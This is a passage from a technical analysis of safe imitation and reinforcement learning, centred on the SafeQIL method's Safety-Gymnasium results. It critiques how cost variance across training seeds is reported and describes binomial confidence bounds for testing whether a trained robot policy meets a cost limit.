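$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[-\log\pi(a|s)\big]\ \le\ \delta,$$

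where D is the set of demonstrated steps. If the agent would choose the demonstrator's action with a probability of 50%, that step contributes 0.69 to the average. At 1%, it contributes 4.6. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit δ, in the same way that other methods enforce a limit on cost.

Unlike SafeQIL, SCOPIL has a link to the real cost, because a known result bounds the difference between two policies' expected costs by the divergence between the policies. A policy close enough to a safe expert must therefore have an expected cost close to the expert's, even if nobody knows the cost function. The bound applies only to the average cost, and the 2025 paper notes that small differences from the expert may incur high costs.

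The constraint in SCOPIL also covers only demonstrated states. If the robot slides into an area that no demonstrator visited, the average above gives it no guidance there. SafeQIL can assign a higher value to actions that lead back to demonstrated states, if the agent has tried them during training. The 2026 experiments don't include SCOPIL, so they don't show which approach leads to lower costs.

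### Pessimism about reward and pessimism about safety

Offline reinforcement learning has a related problem. The critic may greatly overestimate the value of an action that is missing from the fixed data set, and the agent cannot correct the error by trying the action. Conservative Q-learning (CQL; Kumar et al., 2020) lowers the Q-values of such actions so that the estimates become lower bounds on the true values.

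Papadopoulos and Vouros present SafeQIL as applying to states the same pessimism that CQL applies to actions. In the example of the robot at the edge of a hazard, CQL would lower the value of turning because the data contain no such turn. SafeQIL would give the turn its normal reward but lower the value of the state it leads to. If the turn led to another demonstrated state, SafeQIL would not penalize the turn. Some offline methods that learn a model of the environment, such as MOReL and MOPO, also apply pessimism to whole regions of states.

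SafeQIL's pessimism also serves a different purpose from CQL's. CQL guards against errors in estimating reward, which more data would reduce. SafeQIL's agent keeps interacting with the environment, so it can correctly learn that the route through a hazard earns more reward. Since no cost signal penalizes that route, the critics have to rate it below its true task value. SafeQIL therefore still needs the pessimism as the agent gains experience, and its success depends on whether unfamiliar states are in fact the dangerous ones. CQL's guarantees about estimated reward do not carry over to cost.

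### Results on four tasks

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They used the Point robot in Goal and Circle, where it has to stay within boundaries, and a car-like robot in Button and Push. They recorded 40 human demonstrations by keyboard for each task because they knew of no public human recordings for these tasks. They trained every method with three seeds, then ran 40 evaluation episodes.

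The experiments compared SafeQIL with unconstrained SAC, the neural-network version of ICRL by Malik and colleagues, VICRL and an imitation method called SAC-GAIL. SAC-GAIL replaces the task reward with a discriminator's score for resembling the demonstrations, so it shows how well imitation alone performs. ICRL appears twice, once with its own best settings and once with VICRL's, because its best settings involve relatively few training steps.

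Each entry gives the mean cost, followed by the mean reward in brackets.

| Method | Goal | Circle | Button | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 34.22 (5.27) | 29.28 (27.06) | 70.11 (−3.81) | 57.20 (−0.62) |
| ICRL, own settings | 62.60 (23.21) | 177.88 (28.36) | 222.01 (0.31) | 203.10 (0.00) |
| ICRL, VICRL's settings | 42.80 (−0.50) | 34.07 (8.21) | 145.94 (−15.83) | 178.81 (1.15) |
| VICRL | 62.97 (21.87) | 5.49 (26.29) | 34.65 (−14.12) | 55.80 (−9.05) |
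| SAC-GAIL | 44.80 (7.17) | 33.95 (11.89) | 98.15 (0.14) | 87.97 (0.76) |
| Unconstrained SAC | 49.15 (27.47) | 392.20 (58.81) | 299.27 (19.49) | 245.36 (1.50) |
| Human demonstrators | 0 (11.39) | 0 (24.28) | 0 (14.11) | 0 (7.46) |

SafeQIL reduced the mean cost by 30% in Goal, 93% in Circle and 77% in both Push and Button, compared with SAC. It also had a lower mean cost than SAC-GAIL and both versions of ICRL in all four tasks. VICRL had a lower mean cost than SafeQIL in three of the four, although Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that SafeQIL consistently reduces cost compared with ICRL and VICRL. In Push the difference in mean cost was only 1.4, and VICRL's reward was much worse in both Push and Button. But in Circle, VICRL had less than a fifth of SafeQIL's cost and almost the same reward.

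The human demonstrators had no cost in any task, and no method matched them. In Goal, Button and Push they also earned more reward than SafeQIL, so doing the task well did not require SafeQIL's remaining cost. The Goal recordings show that people can earn a positive reward without touching a hazard, at least in the layouts they faced, which helps in interpreting Tetteh and Fleming's negative results on that task.

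SafeQIL's mean cost was above Ji and colleagues' limit of 25 in all four tasks. SafeQIL was not trained to meet that limit, but a user who required it could not deploy these policies. Its mean reward was negative in Button and Push. If reward in those tasks also measures progress towards a target, a robot that never moved would have scored higher, at about zero.

ICRL and VICRL build on PPO, so their fairest baseline is unconstrained PPO with the same settings. In the Goal task, PPO had a mean cost of 60.99 with ICRL's settings and 57.17 with VICRL's. ICRL (62.60) and VICRL (62.97) did no better, which suggests that their inferred constraints gave almost no protection there. ICRL had this result even though it limited its learned cost to zero. In the Circle task, however, VICRL had a mean cost of 5.49, compared with 408.74 for PPO.

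To choose the best method for each task, Papadopoulos and Vouros divided the percentage drop in cost by the percentage drop in reward, both relative to SAC. On the means alone, SafeQIL had the highest ratio only in Goal (0.38). VICRL had the highest in Circle (1.78 against 1.71), and SAC-GAIL in Button (0.68 against 0.64) and Push (1.30 against 0.54). They still preferred SafeQIL in Button because its pessimistic cost, the mean plus a standard deviation across seeds, was lower.

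The ratio depends heavily on how much reward SAC earned. In Push, SAC earned only 1.50, so SafeQIL's loss of about 2 units is a drop of 141%, while its loss of 22 units in Goal is a drop of only 81%. As a result, the ICRL version in Push has a ratio of 1.16, about twice SafeQIL's, although its cost is 178.81 and SafeQIL's is 57.20.

Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned all the methods to improve this trade-off, which requires knowing the true cost. For SafeQIL, they tried several weights for the gradient penalty and chose one for each task. Someone without a cost signal could not tune the method this way and might get worse results.

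### Removing parts of SafeQIL

Papadopoulos and Vouros also removed individual terms and retrained the agent on the Goal task.

| Version | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete SafeQIL | 5.27 | 34.22 |
| Without the maximum in the bound | −10.62 | 15.47 |
| Without the out-of-distribution term | 1.07 | 44.99 |
| Without the demonstration term | −3.71 | 8.41 |
| Without the SAC term | 2.67 | 15.42 |

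Without the maximum, the penalty becomes (Q − Q̂)², so an estimate of 7 with a bound of 9 now incurs a penalty of 4. The term also raises the values of unfamiliar states, up to the value of a demonstrated step. According to Papadopoulos and Vouros, the critic's values then no longer distinguish safer states from less safe ones. This version had the lowest mean reward of any, at −10.62.

Of these terms, only the out-of-distribution term raised the mean cost when removed, to within about 4 units of SAC's. Without it, the SAC term still trains the estimates for unfamiliar states, with a small weight. When an estimate is below the upper bound, no other term counteracts the SAC term on that step, so the agent may come to value the state by its task reward alone. The penalty log φ therefore probably did more than the upper bound to lower the average cost. Removing the bound lowered the mean cost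 slightly, to 29.02, though results varied more between seeds.

Removing the demonstration term produced the lowest cost in the table but a negative reward. Papadopoulos and Vouros explain that the agent loses its guidance towards safe routes and does little except avoid risk. The bound may also become unreliable, because it uses Q-values for demonstrated steps, and the critics no longer learn those values from the recordings.

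Without the SAC term, the agent earned half as much reward at less than half the cost. The demonstration term was then the only one that trained the critics on task reward, so the agent could learn little from the rewards it earned in familiar states.

These comparisons come from a single task, and Papadopoulos and Vouros chose the weight of the gradient penalty separately for each version. The weight matched the complete method's when they removed the maximum or the SAC term, but differed when they removed the out-of-distribution or demonstration term, so part of the change in those two rows may come from the weight.

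## What cost variation across training seeds shows

The costs in SafeQIL's results are averages over three training runs, reported with standard deviations, such as 34.22 ± 2.71 in the Goal task. Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude from these standard deviations that SafeQIL has "significantly tighter worst-case safety bounds" than SAC-GAIL, the imitation method. But a standard deviation across seeds measures how much training runs differ, and a policy's worst episodes can have very high costs even if every run produces the same policy.

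### Splitting the variance

Suppose someone trains the same algorithm with many seeds. Policy i has a mean cost of μ_i, and the costs of its episodes have a variance of σ_i². If μ is the average of all the μ_i, the cost C of an episode from policy i satisfies

$$C-\mu=(C-\mu_i)+(\mu_i-\mu).$$

Now square both sides and average over the episodes of policy i. The product of the two brackets drops out, because C − μ_i averages zero and μ_i − μ is the same for every episode. Averaging over seeds as well gives

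$$\mathrm{Var}(C)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}_{\text{within-policy}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_i)}_{\text{between-seed}}.$$

Three invented algorithms show why the two parts matter for different reasons.

| Algorithm | Mean cost | Within-policy standard deviation | Between-seed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven episodes: every policy costs 0 in 90% of episodes and 250 in 10% | 25 | 75 | 0 |
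| Uneven training: 90% of seeds give a policy that always costs 0, 10% give one that always costs 250 | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| Consistently costly: every policy always costs 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm with uneven episodes and the one with uneven training produce the same overall mix of episode costs, with a total variance of 5,625, but they differ for a user, who deploys only one policy. With uneven episodes, one episode in ten costs 250 whichever policy the user picks, and retraining doesn't help. With uneven training, nine users in ten get a harmless policy, and the other gets a policy that costs 250 in every episode.

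A single test episode would identify the bad policy if someone can measure its cost. When the constraint is unknown, as SafeQIL assumes, the user may be unable to measure the cost. A study with three seeds could also miss the problem, because there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that all three policies would be harmless and the published cost would be 0 ± 0.

An algorithm that incurs the same high cost on every seed has no variance, and real methods come close to this. An agent that always takes the shortest route through the hazards, for example, has a very predictable cost. In the Circle task, unconstrained PPO had a mean cost of 408.74 with a standard deviation of 2.76, about the same as SafeQIL's 2.71 in the Goal task. In Goal, unconstrained SAC (2.21) and PPO with VICRL's settings (1.68) both varied less than SafeQIL.

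### Noise from the test episodes

Nobody observes μ_i directly. Researchers run n test episodes with each policy and average their costs, and this average also varies by chance. If the episodes are independent, its variance across seeds is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar C_i)=\mathrm{Var}(\mu_i)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}.$$

With 40 episodes per seed, as in SafeQIL's evaluation, the seed averages for the algorithm with uneven episodes would have a standard deviation of 75/√40 ≈ 11.9. A table would show roughly 25 ± 12, and a reader might conclude that training is unreliable, although all the policies are identical. Subtracting the estimated variance due to noise from the variance of the seed averages would correct this. That estimate requires the spread between episodes, which SafeQIL's tables don't include.

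Noise from averaging over 40 test episodes could account for all of the 2.71 spread between SafeQIL's policies in the Goal task if each policy's episode costs had a standard deviation of about 17. That would not be unusual, since Tetteh and Fleming's results for CPO on the same task, from the section on average limits, imply a standard deviation of at least 40. Over 40 episodes, that would produce noise of at least 6.3. SafeQIL's costs may vary less between episodes than CPO's, but its published figures aren't enough to tell whether its three policies differed in mean cost at all.

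Running more test episodes reduces this noise but does not replace further training runs. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a 2026 paper on training language models, treats evaluations of one trained policy as repeated measurements and the training seed as the unit of analysis. Suppose three policies have mean costs of 28, 28 and 154, each with a within-policy standard deviation of 50. Treating all 120 of their test episodes as independent gives a standard error of 7 for the algorithm's mean cost, while treating each policy as one observation gives 42.

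### Mean plus one standard deviation

To compare methods in the worst case, Papadopoulos and Vouros calculate a pessimistic cost,

$$\tilde C=m+s,$$

where m is the mean cost across seeds and s is the standard deviation across seeds. They call it an upper bound. For SafeQIL in the Button task it is 70.11 + 72.96 = 143.07.

Even with the true mean and standard deviation, this is a weak bound on the cost of a new training run. Cantelli's inequality, from the section on the high-cost tail, allows a run's mean cost to reach that level with a probability of up to

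$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+s^2}=50\%.$$

If the mean costs of different runs have a Gaussian distribution, the probability is 16%, or 24% after accounting for the error in estimating m and s from three seeds.

The pessimistic cost is also based on a policy's mean cost, so it gives little information about single episodes. With enough test episodes, the algorithm with uneven episode costs would have a pessimistic cost of 25, even though a tenth of its episodes cost 250.

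Making a policy safer can raise the pessimistic cost, because an unusually safe run increases the standard deviation just as an unusually dangerous one does. If all three policies have a cost of 30, the pessimistic cost is also 30. If one of them improves to a cost of 3, the mean falls to 21, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 15.6, so the pessimistic cost rises to 36.6.

### Which seeds could produce 70.11 ± 72.96?

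Papadopoulos and Vouros published only the mean and standard deviation of the three Button policies' costs, but costs can't be negative, which limits what the three individual costs could have been. The reconstruction below assumes that they used the sample standard deviation, which divides by the number of seeds minus one.

One of the three costs must be well above the other two, because if they were evenly spaced, the lowest would be 70.11 − 72.96 = −2.85, and a cost cannot be negative. The three costs are about 28, 28 and 154 if the lower two are equal, and about 0, 65 and 146 if the lowest is zero.

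These are the two extremes, so the highest of the three costs must lie between 145.6 and 154.4, above the "upper bound" of 143.07. If the standard deviation was instead calculated by dividing by the number of seeds, the highest cost would be between 171 and 173, even further above the bound. With three seeds and the sample standard deviation, the highest cost exceeds the pessimistic cost whenever the middle one is below the mean. This is also true of VICRL's result in the Push task, 55.80 ± 71.45, where the highest cost must be at least 136 and the pessimistic cost is 127.25.

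If the costs were 28, 28 and 154, none of the policies would have a cost near the mean of 70. Two would be just over the usual limit of 25, and the third would be about six times the limit. A user who trains only once cannot know which kind of policy they have.

### Comparing the bound with every baseline

Papadopoulos and Vouros support their claim about tighter bounds by citing SafeQIL's pessimistic cost of 143.07 in Button, compared with 179.69 for SAC-GAIL. The full comparison is below.

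| Method | Goal | Circle | Button | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 36.93 | 37.69 | 143.07 | 87.22 |
| ICRL, own settings | 72.47 | 184.58 | 395.62 | 240.34 |
| ICRL, VICRL's settings | 78.23 | 50.81 | 169.48 | 239.50 |
| VICRL | 73.78 | 6.30 | 58.01 | 127.25 |
| SAC-GAIL | 63.40 | 61.97 | 179.69 | 98.54 |
| Unconstrained SAC | 51.36 | 396.58 | 319.88 | 273.88 |

SafeQIL has a lower pessimistic cost than SAC-GAIL in all four tasks. It has the lowest of any method in Goal and Push, but VICRL's is less than half of SafeQIL's in Button and about a sixth of it in Circle. VICRL's very low reward in Button is a good reason not to use it there, but it doesn't tighten SafeQIL's cost bound.

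The word "significantly" also lacks support. The difference between SafeQIL's mean cost and SAC-GAIL's is not statistically significant in any of the four tasks under Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume equal variances. The lowest p-value is about 0.2, in Push, where SafeQIL's costs varied almost three times as much between seeds as SAC-GAIL's (30.02 against 10.57). In Button, the p-value is 0.68.

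Three seeds can be enough to detect a large and consistent difference. SafeQIL's reduction in mean cost compared with unconstrained SAC in the Goal task has a p-value of about 0.002, and VICRL's advantage over SafeQIL in the Circle task has a p-value of about 0.04.

### Does the state-specific bound stabilise training?

Papadopoulos and Vouros draw a second conclusion about variance from versions of SafeQIL with parts removed. One version, which no longer used similarity to choose the demonstrated step that sets the upper bound on an estimated value, had a mean cost of 30.25 ± 19.10 in the Goal task. Another, with no upper bound, had a mean cost of 29.02 ± 14.03. The complete method had a higher mean cost but much less variation, at 34.22 ± 2.71. According to the paper, this confirms that state-specific bounds are crucial for consistent learning.

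The means don't show whether the bound raises or lowers the cost. Welch's test gives p-values of 0.76 for removing similarity and 0.59 for removing the bound. The 95% interval for the effect of removing similarity extends more than 40 units in each direction, so the cost could rise by a very large amount or fall to zero.

The difference in spread is the stronger evidence. An F-test compares two variances by their ratio F, with the larger one on top. For three seeds on each side and Gaussian seed averages, the two-sided p-value is simply

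$$p=\frac{2}{1+F}.$$

Removing similarity gives F = (19.10/2.71)² = 49.7 and p = 0.04. With three seeds per version, one standard deviation must be more than 6.2 times the other for p to fall below 0.05. The table gives the test results for all six versions.

| Version | Mean cost | Standard deviation | p-value against the complete method's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete SafeQIL | 34.22 | 2.71 | |
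| Without state similarity | 30.25 | 19.10 | 0.04 |
| Without the bound | 29.02 | 14.03 | 0.07 |
| Without the SAC term | 15.42 | 13.81 | 0.07 |
| Without the maximum in the bound | 15.47 | 8.67 | 0.18 |
| Without the out-of-distribution term | 44.99 | 4.95 | 0.46 |
| Without the demonstration term | 8.41 | 3.76 | 0.68 |

One p-value of 0.04 among six comparisons is not surprising. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, would require a p-value below 0.008. The F-test is also sensitive to non-Gaussian data, and costs are often skewed. Removing the SAC term increased the spread about as much as removing the bound, so the effect may not be specific to the bound.

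All six comparisons depend on the complete method's standard deviation of 2.71, which is a very imprecise estimate because it comes from only three seeds. Under the same Gaussian assumption, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate. This gives 1.4 to 17.0 for the complete method and 9.9 to 120 for the version without similarity, so the two intervals overlap.

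The standard deviation of 2.71 may be unusually low. When Papadopoulos and Vouros trained the complete method on larger sets of demonstrations for the same task, the standard deviations were 9.95, 10.66 and 8.40. With a standard deviation of 10 in place of 2.71, the p-values would be 0.43 for removing similarity and 0.67 for removing the bound. The version without similarity also had a gradient-penalty weight of 0.05 instead of 0.01, which could affect the spread.

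The bound may well stabilise training, but establishing this would take more seeds and a comparison that keeps the other settings the same. It would also help to know how the released code selects demonstrated states, since the printed formula picks the least similar one.

### More demonstrations, often more variation

The larger sets belong to a study of how much demonstration data the methods need. Papadopoulos and Vouros doubled the number of human recordings three times and retrained every method with three seeds. SafeQIL had these mean costs and standard deviations:

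| Recordings | Goal | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34.22 ± 2.71 | 57.20 ± 30.02 |
| 80 | 29.50 ± 9.95 | 58.10 ± 17.86 |
| 160 | 34.14 ± 10.66 | 100.13 ± 10.22 |
| 320 | 43.91 ± 8.40 | 77.28 ± 44.47 |

In Goal, SafeQIL's mean cost was highest when it trained on the most recordings, even though more data would normally make an imitating agent more reliable. In Push, its least safe policies, those with the highest mean cost, also had the smallest standard deviation in cost across seeds.

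Papadopoulos and Vouros report that nearly all the methods generally got worse with more data, but their results on the variation in cost are more mixed. Across five methods, two tasks and three doublings of the data, the standard deviation rose in 17 of 30 cases, about what chance would give. SafeQIL's pessimistic cost in Push fell from 87.22 to 75.96 at the first doubling, then rose to 110.35 and 121.75, so it did not weaken progressively, as they describe it.

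Their explanation is that the human demonstrator's strategy drifted. They collected the recordings over several days, and the demonstrator may have handled the same arrangement of obstacles differently. An agent that sees only the current state then has to reconcile different actions in almost identical situations. ICRL and VICRL may infer a constraint that is too broad or in the wrong place, and SafeQIL may retrieve conflicting bounds for similar states. They suggest giving the networks a memory of earlier steps so the agent can recognise which strategy the demonstrator was following.

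The demonstrator does seem to have changed. In Push, the demonstrators' average reward rose from 7.46 for 40 recordings to 8.96 for 320. If each larger set contains the smaller ones, the last 160 recordings must have averaged 9.33. However, Papadopoulos and Vouros only hypothesize that drift is linked to variation; they did not test it. They could test it by training on 40 recordings from a later session, or by comparing 160 recordings from one session with 160 from several. If drift is the cause, variation should increase only when the sessions are mixed.

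Tuning is another possible cause, because SafeQIL's gradient-penalty weight was chosen separately for each set of recordings. In Goal, it was 0.01 for 40 recordings, 0.05 for 80 and 0.0005 for 160. With only three seeds, chance alone could also produce changes of this size.

All three seeds of each method used the same recordings, so the standard deviations don't include the variation that a different demonstrator or another day's recordings would cause. Measuring that variation requires several independent sets of demonstrations, each with several seeds.

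### When the price of cost keeps swinging

In methods with a Lagrange multiplier, some of the variation between seeds can come from when training stops. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced many violations during training to oscillation and overshoot. The multiplier rises as long as the mean cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The cost then falls well below the limit, the multiplier falls, and the cycle repeats.

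A simplified model shows why this can continue indefinitely. Let x be the mean cost minus the limit, and let y be the multiplier minus the value at which the cost would stay constant. If a and b are the speeds at which the policy and the multiplier adapt, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-a\,y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=b\,x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d^2x}{dt^2}=-ab\,x.$$

This is the equation of a frictionless pendulum making small swings. Control engineers call the ordinary multiplier update integral control because it adds up past errors. Stooke and colleagues add a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is changing. In the simplified model, a proportional term K_P x changes the equation to

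$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2}=-aK_P\frac{dx}{dt}-ab\,x,$$

and the additional term acts like friction.

Suppose the mean cost swings between 5 and 45 around a limit of 25, and runs with different seeds stop at random points in the cycle. The final costs then have a standard deviation of 20/√2 = 14.1, and half of the policies exceed the limit. Yet every run has the same average cost over a whole cycle. A large spread of final costs may therefore mean that stopping training at a different point would produce a good policy.

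Comparing several late checkpoints (copies of the policy saved during training) would show whether this is happening. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) averages each seed's reward over its last checkpoints. For DQN, a standard algorithm, rewards vary more across seeds when only the final checkpoint is used. Averaging gives a fairer comparison of algorithms, but a user deploys one checkpoint, so variation between checkpoints is still a risk. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) therefore measures variation over time separately from variation across runs.

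Damping the multiplier helps in many tasks. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared PPO using an ordinary multiplier with PPO using a damped, PID-controlled one on *CRAX*, a fast suite of simulated safety tasks. The PID version exceeded the limit by less during training in every task where either version exceeded it, although the two ended up with similar results.

Adding constraints makes the tuning harder. In *LOCU* (2026), a PID controller with several constraints kept the costs fairly stable only within a narrow range of settings. Using a separate multiplier for each state, as in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, also makes the tuning harder. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and ordinary and PID multipliers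 are special cases of this method.

These swings probably don't explain the variation in SafeQIL's experiments. SafeQIL has no multiplier, and ICRL and VICRL ran with a limit of zero on a learned cost that is never negative, so the ordinary update can only raise their multipliers.

### Plots without the extreme points

Some published plots leave out the highest costs. The *Case Study* for OmniSafe, a software library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, shows the distributions of episode reward and cost during training for several of its algorithms. According to the captions, the data come from five seeds, and the plots exclude points more than three standard deviations away. The page uses these plots to compare the algorithms' extreme violations, and describes PPO with an ordinary multiplier as having larger extremes than PPO with a PID controller.

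Such a filter can remove the episodes that matter for worst-case safety. Suppose 5% of episodes cost 500 and the rest cost nothing. The mean is 25 and the standard deviation is 109, so a filter applied to all the episodes together removes everything above 352. The remaining episodes all cost nothing, so the policy looks perfectly safe. When episodes have only two possible costs, the filter removes every high-cost episode if fewer than 10% of episodes are high-cost, however high that cost is.

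A filter on the averages of five seeds would have no effect, because none of five values can be more than 1.8 sample standard deviations from their mean. The problem therefore concerns plots of individual episodes. The captions describe only OmniSafe's plots, so they don't show whether the library's published tables exclude anything.

### What to report, and with how many seeds

With three seeds, printing each seed's mean cost takes hardly more space than printing a mean and a standard deviation, and readers don't have to reconstruct the individual values. A confidence interval then shows how precisely the seeds estimate the algorithm's mean cost. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) uses the standard deviation to describe variation across runs and the confidence interval to describe uncertainty about the mean.

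That paper calculates its interval as 1.96 standard errors on each side, which is too narrow for very few seeds. With three seeds and Gaussian results, such an interval contains the true mean only 81% of the time instead of 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, uses Student's t distribution instead:

$$m\pm t_{n-1,\,0.975}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

With three training seeds, the t factor for a 95% confidence interval is 4.30. The interval for SafeQIL's mean cost in the Goal task is then 27.5 to 40.9, entirely above the usual limit of 25. In the Button task, the interval extends from below zero to 251.

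The textbook often recommends bootstrap intervals because reinforcement learning results tend to be skewed. A bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed seeds and measures how much their means vary. But it can't produce a seed worse than those observed, and with three seeds, about 30% of the samples leave out the highest cost. The textbook also recommends correcting for multiple comparisons when a study compares many methods and tasks.

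The table below shows how strong a conclusion each number of seeds supports. The middle columns assume that seed averages are Gaussian, and the last column applies to studies in which every policy met the limit on mean cost.

| Seeds | Half-width of the 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for the true standard deviation | Lower limit for the chance that a new run also meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
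| 3 | 2.48 s | 0.52 to 6.28 s | 44% |
| 5 | 1.24 s | 0.60 to 2.87 s | 57% |
| 10 | 0.72 s | 0.69 to 1.83 s | 72% |
| 20 | 0.47 s | 0.76 to 1.46 s | 84% |
| 50 | 0.28 s | 0.84 to 1.25 s | 93% |

The last column uses the Wilson interval, whose lower bound is n/(n + 1.96²) when all n runs succeed. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* reports this interval for the chance that a new seed learns its task, based on 50 seeds. Applied to safety, the interval estimates the chance that a new seed meets the cost limit, which a user who trains one policy is likely to want to know. Even if all three seeds in a study meet the cost limit, the data are compatible with a failure rate of more than half.

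Tomilin and colleagues measured the effect of the number of seeds by training eight methods with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. On average, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and it narrowed only slowly after that. They used ten seeds for their main results, which gave intervals of about ±5% on the easiest tasks and ±30% on the hardest, where some runs never learn a useful policy.

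In two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. The three-seed results alone would not have revealed this. SafeQIL's 2.71 could be a similar case.

Detecting a small difference between methods takes far more seeds than detecting a large one. *What Broke & Why*, a 2026 work on reinforcement learning after a model's initial training, calculates that with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 99. These figures match the standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level. If the published estimates for SafeQIL were exactly right, confirming the difference in mean cost would take about 60 seeds per version for the bound and 186 for state similarity.

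Some advice on reliable evaluation is unsuitable for safety because it is meant for comparing typical performance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the interquartile mean, which Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2021 to make comparisons less sensitive to unusual seeds. This measure discards the top and bottom 25% of runs before averaging. If 4 out of 20 training runs produce a dangerous policy, the interquartile mean cost across the 20 runs excludes all four.

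*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* defines two measures of the worst results. "Risk across runs" is the CVaR of final performance across all training runs, so when applied to cost, it averages the costs of the worst policies. "Risk across fixed-policy rollouts" is the CVaR over the episodes of one trained policy. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) combines the CVaR over episodes with the variation across runs. According to that paper, researchers need fewer runs to find the best agents when runs vary little.

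The result also depends on whether CVaR is calculated before or after combining seeds. Eckel and colleagues calculated the CVaR over 100 test episodes for each policy, then averaged the results over three seeds. For the algorithm with uneven training, averaging each policy's CVaR over many seeds gives 25, because nine policies in ten have a CVaR of 0 and the tenth has a CVaR of 250. Pooling all the episodes first gives a CVaR of 250 for the worst 10%. For the algorithm with uneven episodes, both calculations give 250. Publishing each seed's mean cost, CVaR and share of episodes over the limit would let readers distinguish uneven training from uneven episodes.

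## Testing a trained policy against a high-probability limit

Someone who wants to use a particular policy needs to know how often its episodes exceed the cost limit. They can estimate this by running the policy, without knowing how other training runs turned out. The number of violations gives an upper bound on the violation probability P(C > d), regardless of the training method or the cost distribution.

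### An exact bound for one policy

The test has four steps.

1. Fix the policy, so that nothing about it changes during or after the test.
2. Choose the cost limit d, the highest acceptable violation probability ε and the confidence level 1 − δ.
3. Run N new episodes. Each starts from a fresh random state, and none of them played any part in training or choosing the policy.
4. Count the episodes that exceed d and compute an upper bound on the violation probability. The policy passes if the bound is at most ε.

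If each episode independently exceeds the limit with probability p, the number of violations k has a binomial distribution. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound p_max is the value of p at which k or fewer violations would occur with a probability of only δ:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{N}{j}\,p_{\max}^{\,j}\,(1-p_{\max})^{N-j}=\delta.$$

With no violations, this reduces to (1 − p_max)^N = δ, so

$$p_{\max}=1-\delta^{1/N}.$$

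If a policy completes 40 test episodes without violating the limit, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation probability per episode is 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2%. A policy that violates the limit in 7.2% of its episodes would still complete 40 episodes without a violation one time in 20. The 95% confidence level means that, whatever the true violation probability is, at most 5% of such tests produce a bound below it.

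The table shows how many episodes a policy needs to pass at 95% confidence.

| Violations observed | To show at most 10% | To show at most 5% | To show at most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |

A short test often rejects good policies. A policy with a true violation probability of 1% gets through 59 episodes without a violation only 55% of the time. A test of 208 episodes that allows up to five violations gives the same assurance about the 5% limit, and the same policy passes it 98% of the time.

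*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) proves the bound for robot tests and notes that no method without added randomness can improve on it. A method with added randomness, from *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024), always gives a tighter bound, most noticeably in small samples, but two testers with identical results can get different bounds. Intervals based on the normal distribution put the violation probability at exactly zero after a test without violations, so *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends Clopper-Pearson for yes-or-no outcomes.

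The human demonstrators in SafeQIL's experiments incurred no cost in 40 recordings per task. Even this would show only that their violation probability was below 7.2%, assuming the recordings were independent and nobody discarded any that contained violations.

The same test works for the joint chance constraint, counting an episode as a violation if it contains any unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues describe training directly under that constraint as quite challenging, but testing it is no harder than testing a limit on total cost. The test cannot confirm an almost-sure constraint, because no number of episodes without a violation shows that the violation probability is zero.

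### Choosing the limit first

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use Clopper-Pearson bounds to test policies from outside suppliers, whose code and training the buyer can't inspect. They trained one of their agents on the eight-hazard Goal task, using TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier and a limit of 25 on mean cost, then ran 10,000 test episodes in each of nine conditions with small disturbances. An episode failed if its cost exceeded d or the robot did not reach the goal, so a robot that avoided all cost by standing still would fail.

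| Cost limit d in the test | Average upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 25 | 47.5% |
| 50 | 19.9% |
| 100 | 3.3% |
| 250 | 1.5% |

With an ε of 5%, the agent passes at d = 100, the limit GS and colleagues used for their main results, but fails badly at d = 25. Its mean cost was about 29, so an agent only slightly over its training limit on average may exceed that limit in almost half of its episodes. A tester who chose d after seeing this table could make the agent either pass or fail.

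### Episodes from three seeds

Suppose policies from three seeds each complete 40 episodes without a violation. Treating these as 120 independent episodes gives a bound of 2.5%. This bound holds for the average violation probability of the three policies, but not for a policy from a new seed. The algorithm with uneven training from the previous section would usually pass this test, even though one in ten of its runs produces a dangerous policy.

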